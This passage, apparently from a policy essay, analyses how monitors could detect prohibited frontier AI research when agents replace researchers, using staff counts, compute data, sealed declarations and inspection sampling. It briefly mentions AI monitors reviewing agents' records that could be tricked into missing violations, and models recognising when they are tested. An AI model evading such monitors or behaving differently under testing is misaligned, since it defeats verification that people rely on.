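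A large staff could also become stronger evidence of a programme, because innocent organisations can automate too. If only 18 of the 900 innocent organisations and 30 of the 100 programmes still had a large research staff, a large staff would raise the chance of a programme to 62.5 percent. But the other 70 programmes would have a small staff, so the monitor would still need another way to find most programmes.

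Agents also remove two advantages of staff data that the table leaves out. The first is early warning. A lab that wanted to double its research effort used to spend months recruiting, which a monitor might notice. Now, if it has spare chips, it can start more copies of an agent in minutes. This matters because, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, a monitor who detects a prohibited training run only after someone has copied the finished model has provided information but no warning.

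The other advantage is that people's time is limited. If an auditor could establish that a researcher had spent the whole week on permitted work, the auditor knew that the researcher had little time for anything else. Now the same researcher may have fifty agents running on a different project. Harack and colleagues make a similar argument for monitoring chips. A country's computing capacity is finite, so the more of it the country accounts for, the less it can use for prohibited work. This argument still holds for chips when agents do the research, but no longer for researchers' hours.

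### Where counts still help

If research depends on human judgement that few people have, a monitor can still learn something by counting how many of those people each organisation employs. Suppose 80 of the 100 programmes employ at least ten people from a register of the few hundred most capable researchers, and only 18 of the 900 innocent organisations do. Finding at least ten such people at an organisation raises the chance that it is running a programme from 10 percent to 82 percent, and finding fewer lowers it to 2.2 percent. This test works even if every programme has a small staff.

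A register has to include the right people, however, and it will miss talented newcomers. It also becomes less useful as AI becomes able to do more of the research. Scher expects most AI research to need both human experts and computing until AI models are good enough at it, after which "only compute is needed". The register would then be as uninformative as the total headcount.

Staff counts can also help when combined with data on computing. In the scenario where 30 percent of programmes need a large staff, suppose that inspectors would find computing the organisation can't explain at 80 percent of programmes and 5 percent of innocent organisations, regardless of staff size. The table shows the chance that an organisation is running a programme after each combination of findings.

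| | Staff size unknown | Small staff | Large staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors find no unexplained computing | 2.3% | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Inspectors find unexplained computing | 64% | 58% | 84% |

Inspecting the computing provides most of the information. If inspectors find no unexplained computing, learning that the staff is small reduces the chance of a programme only from 2.3 to 1.8 percent. The staff count matters more when they do find some, because a large staff then raises the chance from 64 to 84 percent. A monitor with too few inspectors could use staff counts to decide which cases of unexplained computing to investigate first.

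The 80 percent figure may be optimistic if so many innovations need fewer than eight chips. A programme that replaces people with agents should be easier to find because it also needs chips to run them, but Scher notes that running a model takes relatively few.

A monitor can also use staff counts to decide what to ask an organisation. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether an organisation's account of itself makes sense, and would be suspicious of an AI company that claimed to spend $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. Similarly, a company that says it has stopped frontier research but still employs 800 research engineers should be able to explain what they do. An auditor can compare the answer with payroll records and with what the engineers say. This check works only on organisations that the monitor already knows about.

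### What a declaration would have to contain

Arms-control treaties often require each party to declare what it has. Harack and colleagues recommend the same for AI, because a monitor with a declaration only needs to find something that contradicts it. A declaration of staff numbers alone would offer little to contradict, and a lab could use agents to multiply its research while the declaration stayed true. A declaration would need most of the items below to describe the work of people and agents together.

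| Item | What it tells the monitor | What it could tell a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff by role and site | Who is available to direct and check research | Hiring priorities, and where important people work |
| Number, type and location of chips | The most computing available for experiments and agents | Targets for sabotage or attack |
| Division of computing between training, experiments, the lab's own agents and customers | Whether agents are taking over the research | When the next model is likely to be ready |
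| Agents' running time, and which models they use | How much work agents do for each person | How far the lab has automated, and with what unreleased models |
| Research spending, split between staff and computing | A check on the other figures | Pay levels and the prices of chips |
| Test scores of the best internal models | Whether results are better than the declared inputs would explain | The size of the lab's lead |
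| Research plans, code and records of agents' work | What the research is for | The research itself |

The least sensitive staff data are also the least informative about agents. A company's total headcount is not very sensitive, and Anthropic published its own to sell shares. A register of named researchers is more sensitive. Harack and colleagues warn that even the location of an important person's home or workplace may matter to national security. They expect armed forces to object to revealing where all their chips are for the same reason.

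Figures that seem harmless on their own can reveal a lab's secrets when combined. Daley points out that a series of summary reports on computing could show how often a lab runs experiments, and that gaps in the series could show how reliable its chips are. Together with data on hiring, power use and publications, even a narrow report might indicate when the lab's next model is due. Rivals can also store the data and analyse them later with better AI. So reporting staff numbers still gives up some secrecy, even though the numbers have become less useful to the monitor.

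Records of what agents write and do would show most directly whether they are working on something prohibited, but they also contain the lab's ideas. Scher proposes that an AI system read the code and records and report only apparent violations, and that people look at the material only when it reports one. Inspectors would then have to make sure that every review took place and that nobody could trick the system into missing a violation. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification describes a related check for training, in which data centres keep logs of what their chips do and inspectors rerun a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust. The *Summary* also calls for methods that don't expose code, training data or the finished model.

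Test scores would be the only item in the declaration that measures research output. If a lab's models improved much faster than its declared staff and computing could explain, the lab might be hiding something. But Scher cautions that nobody can reliably predict how much better a model should get from given inputs, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. An unexplained jump would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation.

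A country can keep more of its information secret by sealing the declaration. Harack and colleagues describe a cryptographic escrow, in which the country uses a formula to turn each entry into a short string of characters and hands over only the strings. Nobody can feasibly work out the entries from the strings. When an inspector later asks to see an entry, the country reveals it, and the inspector repeats the calculation to confirm that nobody has changed it.

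Suppose a declaration has 1,000 sealed entries, each describing one research team, and 10 are false. If inspectors open 50 at random and can recognise a false entry, they have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. For a 95 percent chance, they would have to open about a quarter of the entries, and the country would have to reveal what those teams' entries contain. Inspectors also cannot find a secret team this way if the country leaves it out of the declaration.

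No formula can determine how much of this a monitor should demand. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required such inspections. In the example of the 1,000 organisations, a government that would have accepted a 1.2 percent chance of a hidden programme may not accept 8 percent. It would then have to ask for data on computing or for the agents' records, which the other side has more reason to refuse than a list of staff.
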